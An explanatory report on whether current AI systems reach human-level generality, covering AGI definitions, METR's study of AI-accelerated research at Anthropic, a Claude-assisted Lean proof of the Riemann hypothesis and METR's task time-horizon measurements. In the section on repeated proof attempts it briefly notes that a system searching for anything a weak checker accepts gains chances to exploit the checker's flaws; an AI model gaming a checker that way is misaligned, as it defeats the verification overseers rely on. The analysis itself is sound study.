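OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Taken literally, that includes nursing and plumbing, which Astra cannot do. Its results on computer tasks are also uneven. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work with typed commands. These scores do not compare Astra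 with people who do such work for a living, so they can't show that it outperforms them.

Nvidia has used a much easier standard, defining AGI as a system that achieves top-tier scores on professional and standardised examinations. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar examination, but few people thought it could replace a law firm. Examinations are useful for testing people because a person who can answer the questions can usually do much else, but the same inference is not safe for a model trained on large numbers of textbooks.

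Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Under this definition, a system that excels at mathematics but fails at an ordinary task does not qualify. In December 2025 Legg named continual learning and some kinds of visual reasoning as things that people did easily but models did not. He has suggested testing a candidate system on many everyday tasks, then giving a team months to search for one that it fails. After its ARC-AGI-3 result, Astra no longer seems likely to fail at learning an unfamiliar game, but the result does not show progress on continual learning.

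Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to quantify this idea in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test uses a model of human abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, with ten points for each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage.

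Astra would certainly score higher than GPT-5 on this profile, particularly for on-the-spot reasoning. But a system that stores no long-term memories cannot exceed 90, however good it is at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength conceals a weakness. Their main example is a very large context window used in place of long-term memory, and the Provider Adapter works in much the same way. Weighting every ability equally is debatable, though, because an employer might tolerate slow speech but not an assistant who has to relearn the job every day.

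Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued the opposite in a *Nature* comment in February 2026. They said that the models of that time, which were weaker than Astra, already had human-level general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman performance, because no individual person has all of these. They are right that critics often hold machines to standards they would never apply to a colleague. Their argument is weaker for abilities that nearly everyone has. People with severe amnesia can be highly intelligent, but they usually cannot hold a job without help, and the popular claim is about machines that do people's work.

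Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets the highest standard. He wants a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the inventiveness of the best scientists. He has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Nobody has shown that Astra could pass this test. The closest results in mathematics came from other systems. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Astra's role was to formalise and check the Navier–Stokes proof. People had already posed both problems, whereas Einstein had to find a new way of describing gravity.

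Legg's definition and the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues best fit the claim that a machine can do people's cognitive work about as well as they can. Hassabis's test is too hard for that claim, since hardly any human would pass it, and Nvidia's is too easy. Astra falls short by both Legg's definition and the Hendrycks profile, mainly because of memory.

### The evidence for current methods

Whether current methods can close the gap depends partly on which methods are included. Until 2024, developers improved their models mostly by pretraining them on more text with more computing power. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that models built by pretraining alone still did poorly in March 2026 on the foundation's first benchmark, from 2019. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024. Today's methods combine pretraining,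 reinforcement learning (training by reward), long reasoning and elaborate harnesses.

People who think current methods are enough can point to many benchmarks that experts wrongly expected to remain difficult for years. ARC Prize had predicted that even machines that solved its games would need far more actions than people, and Astra's results disproved this within six months.

The most detailed evidence about the pace of progress comes from Anthropic, where the testing organisation METR worked from August to October 2026. Its staff saw results for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measures progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI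 to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the company's progress over that year would have taken about two years.

METR was confident that training compute, which had not been growing faster, did not explain the change. Its rough guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Human researchers still led the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

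In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it could be consistent with the company as a whole working twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if a twelvefold speedup applied to 55 per cent of the work and the rest continued at its old pace, the work overall would go about twice as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow and that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

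METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that might stop progress within twelve months, and saw no evidence of significant ones. But its understanding changed several times as new information came in, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it is "not confident" in the assessment. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

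The report is good evidence that current methods were still producing gains as of October 2026, but weaker evidence that they are enough to reach human-level AI. An index of easily verified tasks could keep rising at double speed even if the models gained nothing in long-term memory or in work that has no clear right answer.

### The case that something is missing

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of those asked, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This figure is still often cited, but it is now of limited use. The survey predates Astra by eighteen months, the respondents did not share one definition of AGI, and the question covered only scaling. Developers never relied on scaling alone, and the arrival of long reasoning suggests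 that the majority was right about pretraining but that the industry still found a way to make progress.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, argues that neural networks do well on material that resembles their training data and become unreliable outside it. He thinks they need explicit symbolic reasoning, as in algebra and ordinary computer programs. ARC-AGI-3 should have been a good test of that claim, and Astra passed it. Marcus can answer that Astra's shorthand looks a lot like algebra. In a separate experiment, with a harness that let it run code, Astra also wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. A network that writes and runs its own symbolic programs is close to the hybrid Marcus has recommended. His opponents can reply that training produced the symbolic part, so nobody had to build it by hand.

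When Huang made his announcement, Marcus cited a test he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning a new video game within hours, translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Astra has done something close to the first two, but there is no comparable evidence that it can write such books.

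Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects that text is the wrong raw material. He compares the data behind a large language model, about 10¹⁴ bytes, with what a young child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

So a child has taken in as much data through the eyes as a model gets from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. LeCun concludes that human-level AI will have to learn how the physical world behaves, mainly from video, by predicting what happens next in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel or word by word.

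The calculation does little to show how much of the visual data matters. Children blind from birth receive none of it and still grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun's objection is most convincing for robots and jobs that involve physical objects, and less convincing for programming or mathematics, where text-trained models have advanced fastest.

Continual learning is the harder problem for defenders of current methods, because nearly every office job depends on it. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. After a pupil tries once and makes a mistake, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play. Patel argued that no pupil could learn the saxophone this way, however thorough the notes.

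Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it. But the same weights store everything the model has learned, so training it on one customer's accounts can make it worse at French or chemistry. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A single workplace also produces little data, and much of it doesn't clearly show what was right. A model that changes every day also needs new safety tests every day.

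Defenders of current methods reply that a model may not need to change its weights if it can read enough. Astra went from knowing nothing about a game to beating the human baseline using only text and stored reasoning, and a larger context window with better notes might let a model learn a job the same way. Developers can also train each new version on what earlier ones encountered, so that models learn every few months, if not every day. Astra's result strengthens this argument, but an ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person less than half an hour, while a new employee keeps learning for years. Nobody has shown that notes and compression work for that long.

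### Forecasts and their definitions

Legg said in December 2025 that there was a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Hassabis said in January 2026 that there was a 50 per cent chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and that it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Hassabis's definition requires more than Legg's, so their forecasts are closer than the dates suggest. Both men spoke before Astra's release.

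After METR's report, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, possibly less than a year away. The forecast concerns AI research, a field where computers can check many of the tasks. A system might reach full recursive self-improvement and still fail Legg's test of ordinary abilities.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and got a much later forecast. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the same question had produced 2060. Some respondents were asked instead when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answer was 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks,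 but the change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years.

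## The Riemann hypothesis proof made with Claude

Forecasters also expected the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that a proof might come around 2050, and forecasts on Metaculus pointed to 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had found a proof after about six weeks of work. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step.

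### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer further along the number line. About 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. Mathematicians have a good estimate, Li(*x*), of how many primes there are up to any number *x*. If the true count is π(*x*), the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant *C* and every *x* from 2 upwards,

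|π(*x*) − Li(*x*)| ≤ *C* √*x* ln *x*

In other words, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis differently in 1859, using the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all these other points have real part ½. Each of them adds a ripple to the count of primes, and a point with a larger real part would add a ripple too big for the bound above.

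Alpöge's files also prove a generalised version, which covers related functions that describe, for example, the primes ending in 7. Many theorems in number theory had depended on this version being true.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The proof is based on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Showing that a zero repeats requires differentiating the polynomial, and there is no known way to differentiate a whole number.

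Alpöge writes that he set the direction by proposing to combine two techniques that worked in a toy version of the problem, and by guiding the project to the corresponding situation in the real one. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude then suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge gives this as one of tens of examples, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

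His account may not be accurate in every detail. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared him and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

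### What is known about how the work ran

Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October and reaches the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. He used an internal version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he has not disclosed his prompts or his computing budget. It is also not publicly known how many sessions or agents he ran, how many attempts failed, or how long Claude worked between his interventions. Even averaged over all 45 days up to the release, the code comes to nearly 390,000 lines a day, which suggests that many instances worked in parallel. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* gives estimates that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing when they attempt such problems, but nobody has published a figure for this attempt.

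An earlier attempt is better documented. In August 2026, Anthropic staff asked Claude to tackle the same hypothesis. Claude failed, but produced a related result as a by-product. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, lists sixty launches of agents. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), one of those agents worked for three hours and 34 minutes and used its tools 53 times. The agent found that an idea another instance of Claude had given it to develop did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested.

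Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market the day before the November announcement, so it had a large commercial interest in the news. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected any cynical reading of it. The company's interest is a reason to be cautious about the account of who did what, because only Alpöge can give it. Outsiders could check for themselves whether the proof is correct, so the company's interest doesn't matter to that question.

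### How Lean checks a proof

A formal checker such as Lean contains a small program called the kernel, which checks a proof one deduction at a time. The kernel accepts a deduction only if fixed logical rules allow it, given the axioms and whatever it has already accepted. This check doesn't depend on knowledge of prime numbers or on how confidently the proof is presented.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a person still has to check three things. The author must not have added extra axioms, which would amount to assuming part of the answer. The files must not contain the command "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. The theorem in the code must also be the famous one. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a formal result about the Riemann hypothesis "verified without sorry", but a reader took five minutes to point to code labeled as a stub,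 or stand-in, for the zeta function.

Alpöge's proof passed on all three points. The formal statement of its theorem comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled every file, confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's, and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran separately written checkers, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three.

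On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library, declared "full confidence" in the proof of the original hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The reviewers worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code. Lean has had bugs, but the proof could be wrong only if several programs in different languages all missed the same error.

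### Shorter versions and human understanding

Alpöge had written that a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said this was a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), though newspapers kept repeating the figure. He also acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary.

Volunteers tried deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and the result never compiled. Two days after Alpöge's apology, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two complete rewrites, one of about 300,000 lines with notes for human readers and one of about 76,000. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that Claude wrote all the code while people gave direction and advice. Sernau's method was to expand the definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, simplify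 it across the old file boundaries, and repackage it. Some parts needed new mathematics. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the shorter rewrite takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter rewrite the next day and found no errors.

No mathematician had read either rewrite in full when Sernau's team released them. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises Rubinstein's 15-step outline of the main argument. The proof constructs objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large. Together, these conditions are very restrictive, because a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 can only be zero. Rubinstein's fuller account had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still had gaps. Two longer expositions, of 1,155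 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and people had not independently reviewed them in full.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but only once it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. No journal had published a complete account by December 2026, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, because the rules predate AI.

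Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome whose own draft proof became public on the same day. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. The draft is more than 900 pages long and takes a completely different approach. Conrad considered it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If his proof holds up, one person could solve the problem without AI, and the clearest advantage of working with Claude was speed.

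### Why a checker makes repetition productive

Tireless work is much more valuable when something can separate the good attempts from the bad. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one attempt in twenty succeeds (*p* = 0.05), 60 independent attempts have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of producing at least one correct proof. On average, three will be right and 57 wrong. A formal checker can discard the wrong ones with little computation, so no mathematician has to referee them. The checker also makes fatigue less of a worry, since bad work late in a run wastes computing time but doesn't get into the proof.

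The gain is larger still when a proof divides into parts. Suppose it needs ten intermediate results, each with the same one-in-twenty chance of being right. Getting all ten right in the same attempt would take about ten trillion attempts on average. If the checker can approve each result separately, the average falls to 200 attempts, because each correct result is kept and only the others need to be tried again.

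A weak checker makes this unreliable. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If about three of 60 attempts were right, it would accept those and about three wrong ones, so an accepted answer would have only about an even chance of being right. On a harder problem, where one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, only about one accepted answer in 500 would be right. More attempts would not improve that proportion, and they would give a system searching for anything the checker accepts more chances to find the checker's flaws.

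The formula also fails if the attempts are not independent, and copies of one model share the same weights. Suppose the model can never solve half of all problems but solves the other half one time in ten. Its average success rate is still one in twenty, yet 60 attempts at a randomly chosen problem have only about a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and a million attempts would do no better. Solving the other problems requires a different approach. Claude's sixty launches in August did not prove the hypothesis, and in the autumn Alpöge supplied a new direction. He was also using an internal version of the model, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to him.

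### Work without a checker

With an expert guiding it, Claude proved a mathematical result that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include a good deal of programming and some AI research. Bridson thinks people should no longer underestimate AI's raw intellectual ability compared with their own.

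Most jobs have no equivalent of Lean. An employer may wait years to learn whether a business plan was sound, and two good editors can disagree about the same chapter. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof can't settle this, but METR has found weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When there is no checker, developers can generate several attempts and take the most common answer, but that answer may be a mistake that many of the attempts share.

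Even within mathematics, Lean can check only part of the work. Mathematicians also explain why results are true and decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and Lean cannot check how well they do either. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering, though her comparison is unfair to anyone who mainly wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

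Claude judged the project's chances badly. Before the announcement, someone asked it how likely such an effort was to prove the hypothesis within 40 days. It answered 0.05 per cent and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". Human experts were wrong too, so the answer doesn't put Claude below them, but being able to prove theorems evidently didn't make it good at predicting whether they would be proved. In the project itself, the hardest judgement to check was which line of attack to try, and Alpöge says he made it. Without access to his prompts, outsiders can't tell whether Claude would have found that line alone.

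## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

The Riemann proof was a single success, and nobody knows how many similar projects would have failed. An employer who wants to give a model a week of work needs to know how often models finish work of that length. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has tried to measure this since March 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls METR's chart of the results the most famous in AI.

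### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time the task takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, nearly all of them in software. The original set ranged from 66 single steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.
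2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the time.
3. The model attempts the same tasks in a harness that lets it use a computer, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100 per cent towards zero as tasks get longer.
5. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 per cent and 80 per cent.

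The curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)^β)

where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *T*₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. Suppose that a model's 50 per cent horizon is eight hours and β is 1. The model would then complete about 89 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

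The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is true on average. In the first study, the models of the time completed nearly all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

### What a twelve-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. People often misread it as how long the model can run. One of METR's tasks, building a system to process payments, took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A model would get the same credit for finishing it in forty minutes as in three days.

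The chart therefore isn't evidence about fatigue or uninterrupted running. A long run also doesn't show that an AI has a long time horizon. For example, one of Claude's agents spent hours on the Riemann hypothesis in August, but those hours can't be converted into a time horizon because nobody timed a mathematician on the same assignment.

A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all 12-hour jobs. The first study covered software tasks whose answers a program could mark. Second Thoughts complained that many people had read it as confirming that AI would be able to replace most remote workers within five years. It thought the study, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

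### From GPT-4 to the November 2026 update

Lee gives METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure below comes from METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
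| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, doubling about every four to five months. Growth sped up during that period. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

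The individual figures are much less certain than they look in the table. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The problem had been growing for months. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that February that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. By the time of Mythos Preview, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

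The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

Two months later METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February, had been 14.5 hours.

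METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing has held up better than its estimates for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis but treated the human times as uncertain, whereas METR had treated each average as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled people, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to its better testers, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

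METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks estimated to take humans much longer, along with more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had earlier used the capability index from METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, or roughly a working week.

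### The constant-hazard model

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most jobs, so it matters how much shorter a task must be for a model to complete it reliably. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that a long task is a chain of smaller steps, and that for each minute the task would take a human, the model is equally likely to make a mistake that causes it to fail.

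Suppose that the chance of a fatal mistake is λ per hour. The chance of getting through a short stretch Δ*t* without one is 1 − λΔ*t*. A task of *t* hours consists of many such stretches, and multiplying their chances together gives e^(−λ*t*). This equals one half when *t* is the 50 per cent horizon, so λ = ln 2 / *T*₅₀, and the formula becomes

*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, with *T*₅₀ as the half-life. If a model completes half of all 12-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

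*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*p*)

For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, this predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 3.9 hours, a 90 per cent horizon of 1.8 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 10 minutes.

By the same formula, a model left alone with a project that takes 720 hours of human work, the number of hours in a 30-day month, would need a 50 per cent horizon of about 4,700 hours to have a 90 per cent chance of finishing without a fatal mistake. That is more than two years of a full-time job. Starting from 12 hours, reaching it would take between eight and nine doublings, or almost three years at one doubling every four months.

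The formula counts only mistakes that ruin the result. An agent that runs its tests, finds an error and corrects it has not failed, so better self-correction lengthens the horizon even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Ord noted that the success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly on long tasks than his formula predicts, perhaps because people are better at repairing their mistakes. He assumes a constant error rate, but clutter in the context window could raise it late in a run.

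### Why measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter

METR's 80 per cent horizons are shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives the 80 per cent figure for Mythos Preview.

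| Model | Measured 50% | Predicted 80% | Measured 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | About 4 h |

The first three rows use the original suite, and the row for Opus 4.6 uses METR's estimate from before the March correction. The mismatch is clear for Opus 4.5, whose 50 per cent horizon was more than twice GPT-5's but whose 80 per cent horizon was only two minutes longer.

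One explanation is that models always fail some kinds of task, however short. A model that can't read a certain type of diagram will fail a five-minute task that depends on one. Suppose that a model always fails 15 per cent of tasks for such reasons and that Ord's formula describes the rest. If its overall 50 per cent horizon is 12 hours, its 80 per cent horizon is about 1 hour and 20 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours under Ord's formula alone. It has no 90 per cent horizon, because it fails 15 per cent of even the shortest tasks. A faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers would have the same effect.

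Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found evidence that fits this explanation. He reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rose with length. Under constant hazard, a model with a one-hour horizon should complete 98 per cent of 2-minute tasks but only 71 per cent of 30-minute tasks. So in that range, something other than length must largely determine which tasks a model fails.

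Fithian's result also implies that a model able to do most 3-minute tasks was already close to doing 30-minute ones. The chart's tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next one, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of the time humans needed, as METR had assumed.

As with repeated attempts at a proof, trying again with a reliable checker helps if a model's failures on 12-hour tasks are accidents, but not if it always fails the same half of the tasks. The average success rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so a time horizon alone can't distinguish them. Running each task many times and comparing success rates across tasks could.

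### Criticism of the chart

Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks and technical report, but objected that METR's blog and social media posts left out the report's qualifications. He also thought METR was wrong to base the whole exercise on the premise that the time a task takes people measures how hard it is. Different things are hard for people and for machines. A pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers instantly, while language models that could write whole programs still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

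The objection is sound for individual tasks. A manager can't tell from a model's horizon whether it will complete a particular two-hour job, even if the horizon is longer than two hours. Across many tasks, though, how long a task takes humans does predict how often models succeed, except in the range where Fithian found the success rate to be flat.

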